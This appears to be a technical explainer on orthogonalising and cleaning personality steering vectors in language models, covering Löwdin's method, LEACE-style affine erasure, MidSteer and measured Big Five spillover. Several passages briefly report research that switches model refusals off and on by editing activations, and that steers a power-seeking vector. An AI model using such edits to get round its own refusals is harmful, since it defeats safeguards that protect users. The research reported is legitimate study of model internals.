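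### Joint orthonormalisation

Löwdin's method treats all the vectors alike, so it does not depend on their order. It comes from quantum chemistry, where, as *Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) recounts, its purpose was to make overlapping electron orbitals orthogonal. If the original trait vectors are the rows of a matrix D, the new ones are the rows of

D' = G^(−1/2) D, with G = DDᵀ

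Torun (2025), in *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G.
2. Replace each eigenvalue λ with 1/√λ and put the matrix back together, which gives G^(−1/2).
3. Multiply the original vectors by that matrix.

The new vectors are orthonormal because D'D'ᵀ = G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2) = I. Many other orthonormal sets span the same space, but this one has the smallest total squared distance from the originals. For unit vectors, this is equivalent to having the highest average retention. On the Big Five matrix, the average is 0.92, compared with 0.85 for Gram–Schmidt in either of the two orders above.

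The method becomes unstable when one trait vector is nearly a linear combination of the others. One eigenvalue λ is then close to zero, and the factor 1/√λ magnifies noise along that axis. The smallest eigenvalue of the Big Five matrix is 0.23, which magnifies noise by a factor of about 2, so the method is stable for this set.

### Orthogonal to each other, but not to the originals

Joint orthonormalisation makes the new vectors orthogonal to each other, but the new Openness vector may still have a component along the original Extraversion vector, which researchers extracted from text about Extraversion.

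The remaining overlap follows from the square root of the Gram matrix. The dot products between the new vectors and the original ones are

D'Dᵀ = G^(−1/2) DDᵀ = G^(−1/2) G = G^(1/2)

The diagonal entries of G^(1/2) are therefore the retentions, and the other entries are the cosines between each new vector and the other traits' original vectors. For two traits with cosine c, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, which gives

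retention = (√(1 + c) + √(1 − c)) / 2

cosine with the other original = (√(1 + c) − √(1 − c)) / 2

With c = 0.682, the two square roots are 1.297 and 0.564. The retention is 0.93, and the new Openness vector still has a cosine of 0.37 with the original Extraversion vector.

The original Openness and Extraversion vectors are 47 degrees apart, and joint orthonormalisation turns each of them outwards by 21.5 degrees to bring them to 90. The new Openness vector is then only 68.5 degrees from the original Extraversion vector. To be orthogonal to that vector, the original Openness vector would have to turn 43 degrees, twice as far.

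| Openness and Extraversion | Retention | Cosine with the other trait's original vector | Cosine between the two new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Joint orthonormalisation | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Each projected against the other's original | 0.73 | 0 | −0.68 |

The last row has the opposite drawback. If each vector loses its component along the other's original, the resulting vectors point partly away from each other, and their cosine keeps its size but becomes negative. When the originals overlap, two vectors in the plane they span can't be orthogonal both to each other and to each other's originals.

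Joint orthonormalisation of all five trait vectors gives retentions of 0.89 for Openness, 0.96 for Conscientiousness, 0.91 for Extraversion, 0.94 for Agreeableness and 0.90 for Neuroticism. The new Openness vector still overlaps with the other four original vectors, with cosines of 0.35 for Extraversion, −0.19 for Neuroticism, 0.16 for Conscientiousness and 0.15 for Agreeableness. These overlaps are about half their earlier size or less.

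Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) study the same transformation for correlated random variables in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, and their results carry over to trait vectors. For each new vector, the squared retention and the squared cosines with the other originals add up to 1, so higher retention means less leftover overlap. If the new Openness vector has a retention of 0.89, overlap with the other four originals still accounts for 21 per cent of its squared length.

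When an experiment reports near-zero cosines after Löwdin's method, those cosines are between the new vectors. If spillover persists, some of it may come from the new vectors' overlap with the original directions, which the method does not remove.

### Shrunken whitening, thresholds and partial removal

Bhandari and colleagues also tried three methods that are meant to remove less. The first, shrunken whitening, blends the Gram matrix with the identity matrix before taking the inverse square root:

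D' = ((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2) D

At γ = 0 this is joint orthonormalisation, and at γ = 1 it changes nothing. Like Löwdin's method, it does not depend on the order of the traits. At γ = 0.5, the Openness and Extraversion pair has a retention of 0.99, but the two new vectors still have a cosine of 0.44 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.57 with the other trait's original vector.

The published diagnostics for this method are inconsistent with its formula. For any γ between 0 and 1, the formula leaves overlapping vectors overlapping, but Bhandari and colleagues report a largest remaining cosine below 10⁻⁸. The reported retention, 0.83 to 0.94, is also identical to that of joint orthonormalisation. Either γ was effectively zero or the code did not follow the formula, so these results are best read as a second run of Löwdin's method.

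The second method, selective removal, subtracts a projection only when the size of the cosine exceeds a threshold τ:

dᵢ ← dᵢ − (dᵢ·dⱼ)dⱼ if |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| > τ

Bhandari and colleagues (2025) adopted a threshold of 0.5 after finding that full orthogonality weakened the steering. In the Big Five matrix, only the Openness–Extraversion and Agreeableness–Neuroticism overlaps exceed 0.5 in absolute value. Projection therefore completely removes the overlap of −0.554 between Agreeableness and Neuroticism but leaves the similar overlap of −0.479 between Openness and Neuroticism unchanged.

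Selective removal can also create new overlaps. If Extraversion loses its component along Openness, its cosine with Conscientiousness changes from 0.04 to −0.26. The result of cleaning a whole set also depends on the order, because one vector in each pair has to change first. Retention is again √(1 − c²) for the vector that changes, or 0.73 for the Openness and Extraversion pair, and 1.00 for the other vector.

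The third method, partial removal, subtracts only a fraction β of the projection:

v' = v − β(v·u)u

retention = (1 − βc²) / √(1 − β(2 − β)c²)

With β = 0.5, the dot product between Openness and Extraversion falls by half, from 0.682 to 0.341. The cosine falls less, to 0.42, because the vector is now shorter. Retention is 0.95. Bhandari and colleagues' version halves only the overlaps above 0.5. It cleans the vectors one after another, so its result also depends on the order.

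For one target vector, neither method has to depend on the order. One can choose the untargeted directions above the threshold, build Q from them, and subtract βQQᵀv from v.

The table below compares the methods on the Openness and Extraversion pair. Its last column gives the ranges that Bhandari and colleagues report across all five traits in Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Does order matter? | Retention of Openness | Cosine with the original Extraversion vector | Reported retention, five traits |
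|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Extraversion first | Yes | 0.73 | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Sequential, Openness first | Yes | 1.00 | 0.68 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Joint orthonormalisation | No | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shrunken whitening, γ = 0.5 | No | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Selective, τ = 0.5, Openness cleaned | Yes | 0.73 | 0 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Partial, β = 0.5, Openness cleaned | Yes | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

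The vectors in the Llama-3-8B experiment probably overlap more than those in the published matrix. Joint orthonormalisation of that matrix gives retentions of 0.89 to 0.96, but the experiment's reported range is 0.83 to 0.94. The retention of 0.85 after partial removal also suggests greater overlap, because halving the overlap with a single direction cannot bring retention below 0.94. At least one trait must therefore have overlapped with several others by more than the threshold.

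Later processing can also undo the cleaning. If Bhandari and colleagues project the five cleaned vectors onto three principal components, the vectors cannot all stay orthogonal to one another. If the projected vectors had equal lengths, their cosines would typically have an absolute value of about 0.4. The follow-up says that steering used projected vectors, but not whether the near-zero cosines were measured before or after the projection.

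### Rescaling the cleaned vector

A projected vector v' is shorter than the original v, so adding it with the same α steers less strongly. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) multiply the projected vector by ‖v‖/‖v'‖ to restore its length. Li and colleagues don't describe this step. Löwdin's method produces vectors of length one without it.

Rescaling the cleaned vector to its original length only partly restores its push along the original direction. After Extraversion is removed, the Openness vector is 0.73 times as long as the original and moves an activation 0.53 times as far along the original Openness direction. Rescaling raises that movement to 0.73 times the original. To restore the full movement, the cleaned vector must be multiplied by 1.87, which makes it 1.37 times as long as the original. When all four other traits are removed, the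 multiplier is 2.35 and the resulting vector is 1.53 times as long as the original.

Rescaling the projected vector makes it longer, so it disturbs the activation more and magnifies everything the projection did not remove. That may be a problem for personality steering, where researchers often choose α as high as fluency allows. Without rescaling, spillover may fall only because the steering became weaker. Readers can check for this if an experiment reports the target contrast alongside spillover.

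### Which directions to remove

The formulas take the untargeted direction as given, but choosing it requires a judgement about what the overlap means, which cannot be made from the geometry alone. Suppose Openness and Extraversion share a component of enthusiasm. Projecting the original Extraversion vector out of Openness treats all of that component as Extraversion. Defining Extraversion instead as what remains after removing Openness from it makes the two orthogonal, so there is nothing to subtract. Joint orthonormalisation splits the shared component evenly between them.

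One could also remove a single direction that the untargeted traits share, such as the average of their four vectors with Neuroticism reversed. This average has a cosine of 0.66 with Openness. Removing it gives a retention of 0.75, compared with 0.65 when all four traits are removed. The cosines with Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Neuroticism fall to between 0.10 and 0.16 in absolute value, but the cosine with Extraversion is still 0.37. If the overlap comes mainly from a general good-versus-bad axis, removing this one direction may be a better tradeoff than removing every trait in full.

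Li and Kasneci learn the direction to remove instead of taking it from a labelled contrast. They search for a direction whose removal restores the model's refusals while changing the steered answers as little as possible. They also tried removing spaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions from a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. On a ten-point scale, the original vector raised the judged behaviour by 1.10 points, and the cleaned versions raised it by 1.11, 0.49, 0.96 and 0.95 respectively. The effect did not shrink steadily as more dimensions were removed, though this result comes from one vector in one model.

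The trait directions should come from the same layer as the steering vector and use the same activation scaling, because rescaling individual coordinates changes the angles between directions. Affine concept erasure also accounts for how the activations vary.

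## What does affine concept erasure add to a plain projection?

Plain projection treats all directions in activation space alike, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. A good classifier for a trait accounts for this, so its readout direction can differ from the trait's difference of means, and a steering vector orthogonal to one can still have a large component along the other. Affine concept erasure corrects for this by using the covariance of the activations. No one appears to have published a test of this correction on personality vectors, so the case for it rests on mathematics and on results for other concepts.

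### The readout direction

Let δ be the difference of means for an untargeted trait such as Extraversion, before any scaling. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, w·h, and compares it with a threshold. Setting w equal to δ seems natural, but it gives weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. If high-trait and low-trait activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

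w = Σ⁻¹δ

The matrix Σ contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on noisy directions and uses correlations between coordinates to cancel noise.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two coordinates. The label z is +1 or −1. The first coordinate, x₁, is also +1 or −1, chosen at random and independently of the label, and the second is x₂ = x₁ + z. The two classes have different averages only in x₂, so δ points along x₂. But x₂ is zero half the time, and zero is equally likely under either label. Subtracting x₁ from x₂ always recovers the label, so the readout direction is (−1, 1). The classifier needs x₁ even though x₁ alone contains no information about the label.

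The gap between w and δ is large in language models too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested how well different directions detect truthful answers and positive reviews in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. A random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time with a covariance-adjusted direction, but only 60 to 89 per cent of the time with δ.

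Adding αv to an activation changes the classifier's score by α(w·v), so a cleaned vector v' leaves the score unchanged only if w·v' = 0. Plain projection instead ensures that δ·v' = 0.

### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) multiplies activations by a matrix and adds a constant so that no linear classifier can recover a concept from the result. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers do no better than guessing if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, for any convex loss function, including the usual ones, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on that class's mean. If the classes share one mean, the classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving the same answer for every input.

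To erase a binary trait, the matrix therefore only has to send δ to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, by average squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it makes the activations vary equally in all directions.
2. Find the component along the whitened δ.
3. Multiply that component by Σ^(1/2), which reverses the whitening, and subtract it from the original activation.

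The same edit is the smallest under any other distance defined by an inner product, such as one that gives some coordinates more weight.

Projecting activations orthogonally to δ also makes the class means equal, so it provides the same guarantee, but it usually changes the activations more. In the example above, orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ unrelated to the label, for a mean squared change of 1. This is an oblique projection, because it doesn't move points at right angles to the surface they land on.

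The size of the edit can greatly affect a model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection. Removing random directions instead left the error at 0.69. The orthogonal method also lacked LEACE's constant term, so the covariance correction may not account for the whole difference.

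### Applying LEACE to a steering vector

For one binary trait, the LEACE matrix has a simple form. The whitened δ is Σ^(−1/2)δ, and its squared length is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which equals w·δ. Projecting along it and reversing the whitening gives P = I − δwᵀ/(w·δ), so the cleaned vector is

v' = v − δ(w·v)/(w·δ)

The dot product of the right-hand side with w is zero, as required. If w and δ point the same way, the formula becomes plain projection. The formula gives the same answer whether Σ is the covariance of all the activations or the covariance within each class, because the two versions of w differ only in length, which cancels in the fraction.

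Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Let δ = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0). The readout direction is then w = (0.25, 1), and the original steering vector v shifts the readout by 0.25.

Plain projection subtracts half of δ from v, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). This shifts the readout by 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375, which is further than v shifted it and in the opposite direction. The LEACE form subtracts a fifth of δ, because w·v is 0.25 and w·δ is 1.25. That leaves (0.8, −0.2), which shifts the readout by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

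| Vector | Value | Shift in readout, w·v' | Dot product with δ | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | +0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Plain projection | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.375 | 0 | 0.71 |
| LEACE form | (0.8, −0.2) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

The LEACE form has higher retention here, but that depends on the steering vector. If v is (0, 1) instead, the LEACE form gives (−0.8, 0.2), with a retention of 0.24, while plain projection again has a retention of 0.71. The readout is most sensitive to coordinates with little variance, so a vector that lies along them loses more.

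An oblique projection can leave a vector pointing partly against its original direction, which an orthogonal projection cannot do. With v = (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.99 with δ, the LEACE form gives (−0.16, 0.04) and a retention of −0.39. An oblique projection can also lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. This limit is 1.17 in the example, but it would be 5.8 if w and δ were 80 degrees apart. Belrose and colleagues found that activations grew in this way until some models produced invalid numbers. They solved the problem by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit increased the total variance.

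To remove several traits at once, put their differences of means in the columns of a matrix D:

v' = v − D(DᵀΣ⁻¹D)⁻¹DᵀΣ⁻¹v

This is the regression formula for plain projection, weighted by Σ⁻¹. LEACE also works with continuous labels, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, but its guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error.

### The constant term and the guarantee

The full LEACE map is r(h) = Ph + b, where b = μ − Pμ and μ is the mean activation. The constant b keeps the average activation where it was. It cancels when one compares a steered activation with an unsteered one:

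r(h + αv) − r(h) = αPv

Cleaning a steering vector therefore needs only the matrix P. The constant matters only if one edits the activations themselves.

LEACE's guarantee does not apply to a cleaned vector. Adding the same vector to every activation moves both class means equally, so the trait remains as easy to read from the activations as before. Cleaning only ensures that adding the vector leaves the score along w unchanged, and scores from a classifier with different weights may still shift.

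The result also depends on a good estimate of Σ. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker handle this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

A larger λ turns w towards δ, so the cleaning formula moves gradually from LEACE to plain projection. In the worked example, setting λ to the average variance, 2.5, gives a cleaned vector of (0.65, −0.35), which shifts the true readout by −0.19, half as much as plain projection does. Sadeghi and Becker found that detection worked best with λ near the average variance, so a practical version of the method would probably also fall between LEACE and plain projection.

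### Does behaviour follow the readout?

Sadeghi and Becker's steering results suggest that the direction that best reveals a trait is not the one that drives the model's answers, which weakens the case for requiring w·v' = 0. They steered along a series of directions from w to δ, choosing the strength so that each direction disturbed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of δ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as δ, which they attribute largely to using different texts for detection and steering.

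They also tried a simple model of steering in which only the push along δ changes behaviour. It correctly predicted which part of the series would steer best in all six cases. If untargeted traits work the same way, plain projection is the better remedy. In the worked example, the LEACE form still pushes activations 60 per cent as far along δ as the original vector, so it could leave 60 per cent of the spillover. Although truthfulness and sentiment are not personality traits, the result weakens the main argument for the covariance correction.

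The limited evidence on the Big Five is consistent with this. Frising and Balcells found their directions by regression, which adjusts for covariance as a classifier does. These directions predicted trait scores and separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, but context in the prompt easily overrode their effect when they were used for steering. The five directions were also approximately orthogonal, unlike the difference-of-means vectors in the Big Five matrix, perhaps partly because of the covariance adjustment. If so, low overlap between readout directions would be weak evidence about spillover from steering vectors.

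One could also make the cleaned vector orthogonal to both δ and w by building an orthonormal basis from the two and subtracting the components of v along both basis vectors. This would leave nothing in two dimensions, but a real model has thousands of dimensions. The extra loss of retention would depend on how much of v lies along the second basis vector.

### Editing the activation itself

Directional ablation edits the activation, not the steering vector. So does affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, introduced, but it can set the component along the untargeted direction to a chosen reference value instead of deleting it. With û as the untargeted direction, scaled to length one, and k as the reference value, the three operations are:

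- Cleaning the vector: h' = h + αv'
- Ablation: h' = (h + αv) − [(h + αv)·û]û
- Holding at a reference: h' = (h + αv) − [(h + αv)·û]û + kû

Ablation and holding both remove the steering vector's own component along û, so there is no need to clean the vector first.

Suppose the component along the Extraversion direction averages 10 for reserved text and 12 for outgoing text. A prompt produces an activation with a component of 11.3, and adding the Openness vector would raise that component by 3.

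| Operation | Extraversion component afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add the original vector | 14.3 |
| Add the cleaned vector | 11.3 |
| Add the original vector, then ablate | 0 |
| Add the original vector, then hold at the reserved average | 10 |

The result of ablation, zero, is far below the level of even the most reserved text. Marshall and colleagues object to ablation for this reason: zero need not mean that a behaviour is absent, because typical activations are often far from the origin. Their method uses the mean activation without the behaviour, r⁻, as its reference point:

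h' = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Here r is the difference of means and proj is the component along r. Setting α to 0 sets that component to its average for text without the behaviour, and setting α to 1 sets it to its average for text with the behaviour.

Marshall and colleagues used the method to turn refusals on and off in ten open-weight models. Refusal depended more on α, and less on whether the request was harmful, than it did when they only added a vector. The control was imperfect, and in Llama 3 8B it worked best with α at −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ablation produced strings of random characters, while affine editing produced readable text. They report that LEACE gave no better control in preliminary runs and often made the results worse. They give no figures for this, but it is one of the few direct comparisons between LEACE and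 a simpler edit for steering.

Holding a component at a fixed value is a bigger problem for personality traits than for refusal. The model would have the same Extraversion component when writing a party invitation as when writing a letter of condolence. Cleaning the steering vector instead lets the component vary with the prompt, as it does in the unsteered model.

Erasing a trait from activations is also different from keeping it at its usual level. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that cannot distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. They therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that changes only the activations of texts with an unwanted property and gives them the same mean as those of texts without it. This edit adds the difference between the two means, which gives the ordinary steering vector a theoretical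 justification. They also derived an edit that matches the two groups' covariances as well as their means, which makes activations less likely to cluster by an attribute such as gender.

For the Big Five, ablation has performed poorly. *The Steerable Self*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, compared three ways of steering the traits in small Llama models. Adding the difference of means raised the judge's average scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Ablation and steering along a classifier's direction produced no reliable change in behaviour. Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* seems to describe the same experiments and says these two methods achieved "partial control at best". Agreeableness and Extraversion responded most reliably to steering, while Neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction.

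Those experiments ablated the targeted trait, so they do not show whether ablation could protect an untargeted one. But they suggest that a trait's expression does not depend on a single component at one layer. If deleting the Extraversion component barely changes how outgoing a model sounds, the model must be able to express Extraversion in other ways, which a steering vector could also affect.

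Changing the weights is another way to suppress a trait. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) trains a model so that prompts designed to bring out a persona produce a smaller component along the persona's direction. Activations then don't need to be edited during use, but the goal differs from that of cleaning a steering vector, which is meant to leave an untargeted trait alone.

### MidSteer

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that ablation is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. In the formulas above, if Σ is the identity, then w equals δ and the LEACE matrix becomes an orthogonal projection. If the mean is zero, the constant term disappears. Activations in a real model meet neither condition, so the two methods differ in practice.

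The main aim of the paper is to replace one concept with another. Subtracting twice as much as LEACE does reverses a concept instead of erasing it, and the authors call this version LEACE-Switch. It works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer turns the source concept into the target and is designed to leave existing examples of the target alone. For two concepts that are equally common in the data, with differences of means δ₁ and δ₂, the edit is

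h' = h + (δ₂ − δ₁)[w₁·(h − μ)]/(w₁·δ₁)

The fraction, in which w₁ = Σ⁻¹δ₁, measures how much of the source concept the activation contains. The edit removes that amount of δ₁ and adds the same amount of δ₂. If δ₂ is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated Σ from 50,000 samples and the concept directions from 1,000.

In the image generator SDXL, all the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch lowered the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3, and the plain version lowered it to 52.9. MidSteer left it at 70.7.

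They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. These are the results at the highest strength in their main table:

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain switching | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The last column is a judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the model could still produce sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics when asked. This rating doesn't measure spillover, which is a change in how the model behaves when nobody asks for the trait, even though sarcasm and creativity are close to personality traits and politeness is closer still.

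The comparison between plain switching and LEACE-Switch comes closest to showing what affine erasure adds. At this strength, plain switching ruined the unrelated concepts, while LEACE-Switch left them intact. At a lower strength, plain switching also left them intact (with a score of 8.45) but hardly reduced toxicity. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance correction, because LEACE-Switch also subtracts the mean activation first. Plain switching subtracts five times the whole component along the concept's direction, including any part that all activations share, so much of the damage may come from not subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean would not improve a cleaned steering vector, because the mean cancels out.

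### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers averages over all the texts used to fit LEACE, and differences can remain within smaller groups. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. Extraversion could similarly be unreadable on average but still readable among answers about parties.

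Nonlinear classifiers may also recover an erased trait. Suppose low-trait activations lie at 0 along some direction, while high-trait activations lie at −1 or +1 equally often. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and could use such information.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tries to hide concepts from nonlinear classifiers by using kernels, which let linear methods work on nonlinear features of the data. The method hid gender well from classifiers that used the same kernel, but other types of classifiers could still recover it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

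Later methods try to match whole distributions instead of just means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection to do this. It keeps the edit linear because nonlinear edits could destroy unrelated information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes a concept gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder that can restore the concept at any chosen value. In principle, this could hold an untargeted trait fixed even if the model encodes it nonlinearly, but it requires training, which projection was attractive partly for avoiding.

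Later layers can compute a trait again after it is erased at one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to each layer in turn, feeding the edited activations into the next layer before fitting the next edit. They also found that the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most. Other researchers had found that parts of speech are easiest to read in BERT's earlier layers, but in their tests erasing parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11.

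*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) may be the closest published work to using LEACE on personality. It applies LEACE to whether a text is political, which is a property of the subject matter. Erasing a concept from activations is also a different task from keeping it out of a steering vector.

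## How much less do the other Big Five traits move?

Making the Big Five vectors orthogonal has reduced spillover only slightly. In the most detailed test, a 2026 follow-up, Bhandari and colleagues compared their original vectors with five cleaned versions. After joint orthonormalisation, the largest spillover for each trait was on average 7 per cent smaller in one model and 15 per cent smaller in the other. But none of the five versions fully removed the other traits' original directions from every vector, so a more thorough projection might do better.

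### The design

Bhandari and colleagues published the study in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct with vectors built using the method from their 2025 paper, which averages differences of means over many layers. They applied each vector at two layers. The first is fixed for each trait and is the layer where a small push most changes the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. The second varies with the prompt and gets 20 per cent of the weight.

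The study compares six versions of the five vectors:

- C0: the original vectors
- C1: shrunken whitening
- C2: sequential orthogonalisation
- C3: selective removal of overlaps above 0.5
- C4: partial removal, which halves overlaps above 0.5
- C5: joint orthonormalisation

The researchers kept the steering strength, the layers and the sampling settings the same throughout, so any differences should come from the vectors.

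For each target trait, the model answered interview-style questions from the Big Five Inventory once without steering, once steered up and once steered down. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. For each vector, subtracting the steered-down ratings from the steered-up ratings gives one contrast for the target trait and four spillovers, one for each of the other traits. A negative spillover means the untargeted trait fell as the target rose.

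### The largest spillover for each trait

The main results give only the largest of the four spillovers for each vector. The letter in brackets shows which trait moved:

| Target trait | Llama, original | Llama, joint orthonormalisation | Ministral, original | Ministral, joint orthonormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −3.5 (N) | −3.0 (N) | 3.3 (A) | 2.8 (A) |
| Conscientiousness | −2.9 (N) | 2.6 (A) | −2.0 (N) | 2.0 (A) |
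| Extraversion | −3.1 (N) | −2.5 (N) | 3.3 (A) | 3.0 (A) |
| Agreeableness | 2.8 (C) | −3.1 (N) | −3.3 (N) | −2.3 (N) |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 (A) | −3.1 (A) | −1.2 (E) | −1.1 (E) |
| Average size | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 2.24 |

The largest spillover shrank in seven of the ten cases, grew in one and stayed the same in two. These changes are small, given that the spillovers began as large as the intended effect. With the original Llama vectors, the average target contrast was also 3.08. This contrast hardly changed after joint orthonormalisation, so weaker steering doesn't explain the drop in spillover.

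Reporting only the largest spillover can hide an improvement. When Llama was steered on Conscientiousness, the effect on Neuroticism shrank from −2.9 to −2.0, but the largest spillover fell only from 2.9 to 2.6 because Agreeableness became the trait that moved most. Tracking whichever untargeted trait moved most before projection gives average reductions of 13 per cent in Llama and 17 per cent in Ministral. Those figures are probably too high, because a value picked for being the largest in one run will tend to be smaller in the next, even if projection has no effect.

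### All twenty pairs

An appendix gives every spillover for the five cleaned versions. The table below has all the scores for Llama after joint orthonormalisation. Each column shows what one steering vector did to the five traits, with the target contrast in bold:

| Trait the judge rated | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
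|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | **2.89** | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | **3.00** | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | **3.67** | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | **3.25** |

The researchers report that the five vectors behind this table have pairwise cosines of almost exactly zero. Yet 19 of the 20 effects on untargeted traits exceed one point, and steering on Openness moves Extraversion slightly more than it moves Openness. The Agreeableness vector moves every other trait by at least 2.4 points.

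There is no such table for the original vectors, so nobody can calculate from the published results how far average spillover fell across all twenty pairs. The cleaned versions can be compared with each other:

| Version | Average size of spillover, Llama | Average size of spillover, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| C1, shrunken whitening | 2.23 | 1.77 |
| C2, sequential orthogonalisation | 1.61 | 1.60 |
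| C3, selective removal | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| C4, partial removal | 2.27 | 1.94 |
| C5, joint orthonormalisation | 2.18 | 1.74 |

Partial removal changes the original vectors least, so it is the best available substitute for them. Average spillover with joint orthonormalisation is 4 per cent lower than with partial removal in Llama and 10 per cent lower in Ministral.

### The version with reversed signs

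Sequential orthogonalisation has the lowest average spillover in both models, but Bhandari and colleagues dismiss it because they say it destroys the meaning of the traits. They had reason to suspect this, because in Llama, steering "up" on Conscientiousness lowered the Conscientiousness score by 3.0 points relative to steering "down", and the effect of steering on Extraversion was also reversed.

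The arbitrary signs of QR decomposition could explain these reversals. *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (2026) makes the signs unique by requiring the decomposition's triangular matrix to have positive diagonal entries.

If the sign is the only problem, multiplying the Conscientiousness vector by −1 gives the most selective vector in the study:

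| Steering Llama on Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint orthonormalisation | 2.89 | 1.44 | −1.11 | 2.56 | −2.00 |
| Sequential, with the sign corrected | 3.00 | −0.11 | −2.33 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

Three of the four untargeted traits barely move, but the effect on Extraversion doubles. Agreeableness also improves, with its average spillover falling from 2.8 with joint orthonormalisation to 1.1 with the sequential method, though its target contrast falls too, from 3.7 to 2.7. Neuroticism gets slightly worse.

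A wrong sign can explain only part of the reversed vectors' behaviour. Exactly reversing a vector should flip the sign of every score. For the Extraversion vector, four of the five scores have the opposite sign from the one they have after joint orthonormalisation, but Agreeableness rises in both cases. The 2025 pipeline includes a check that each vector points the right way, so either the researchers did not repeat the check after cleaning or it failed. They could settle the matter by correcting the signs and rerunning the test.

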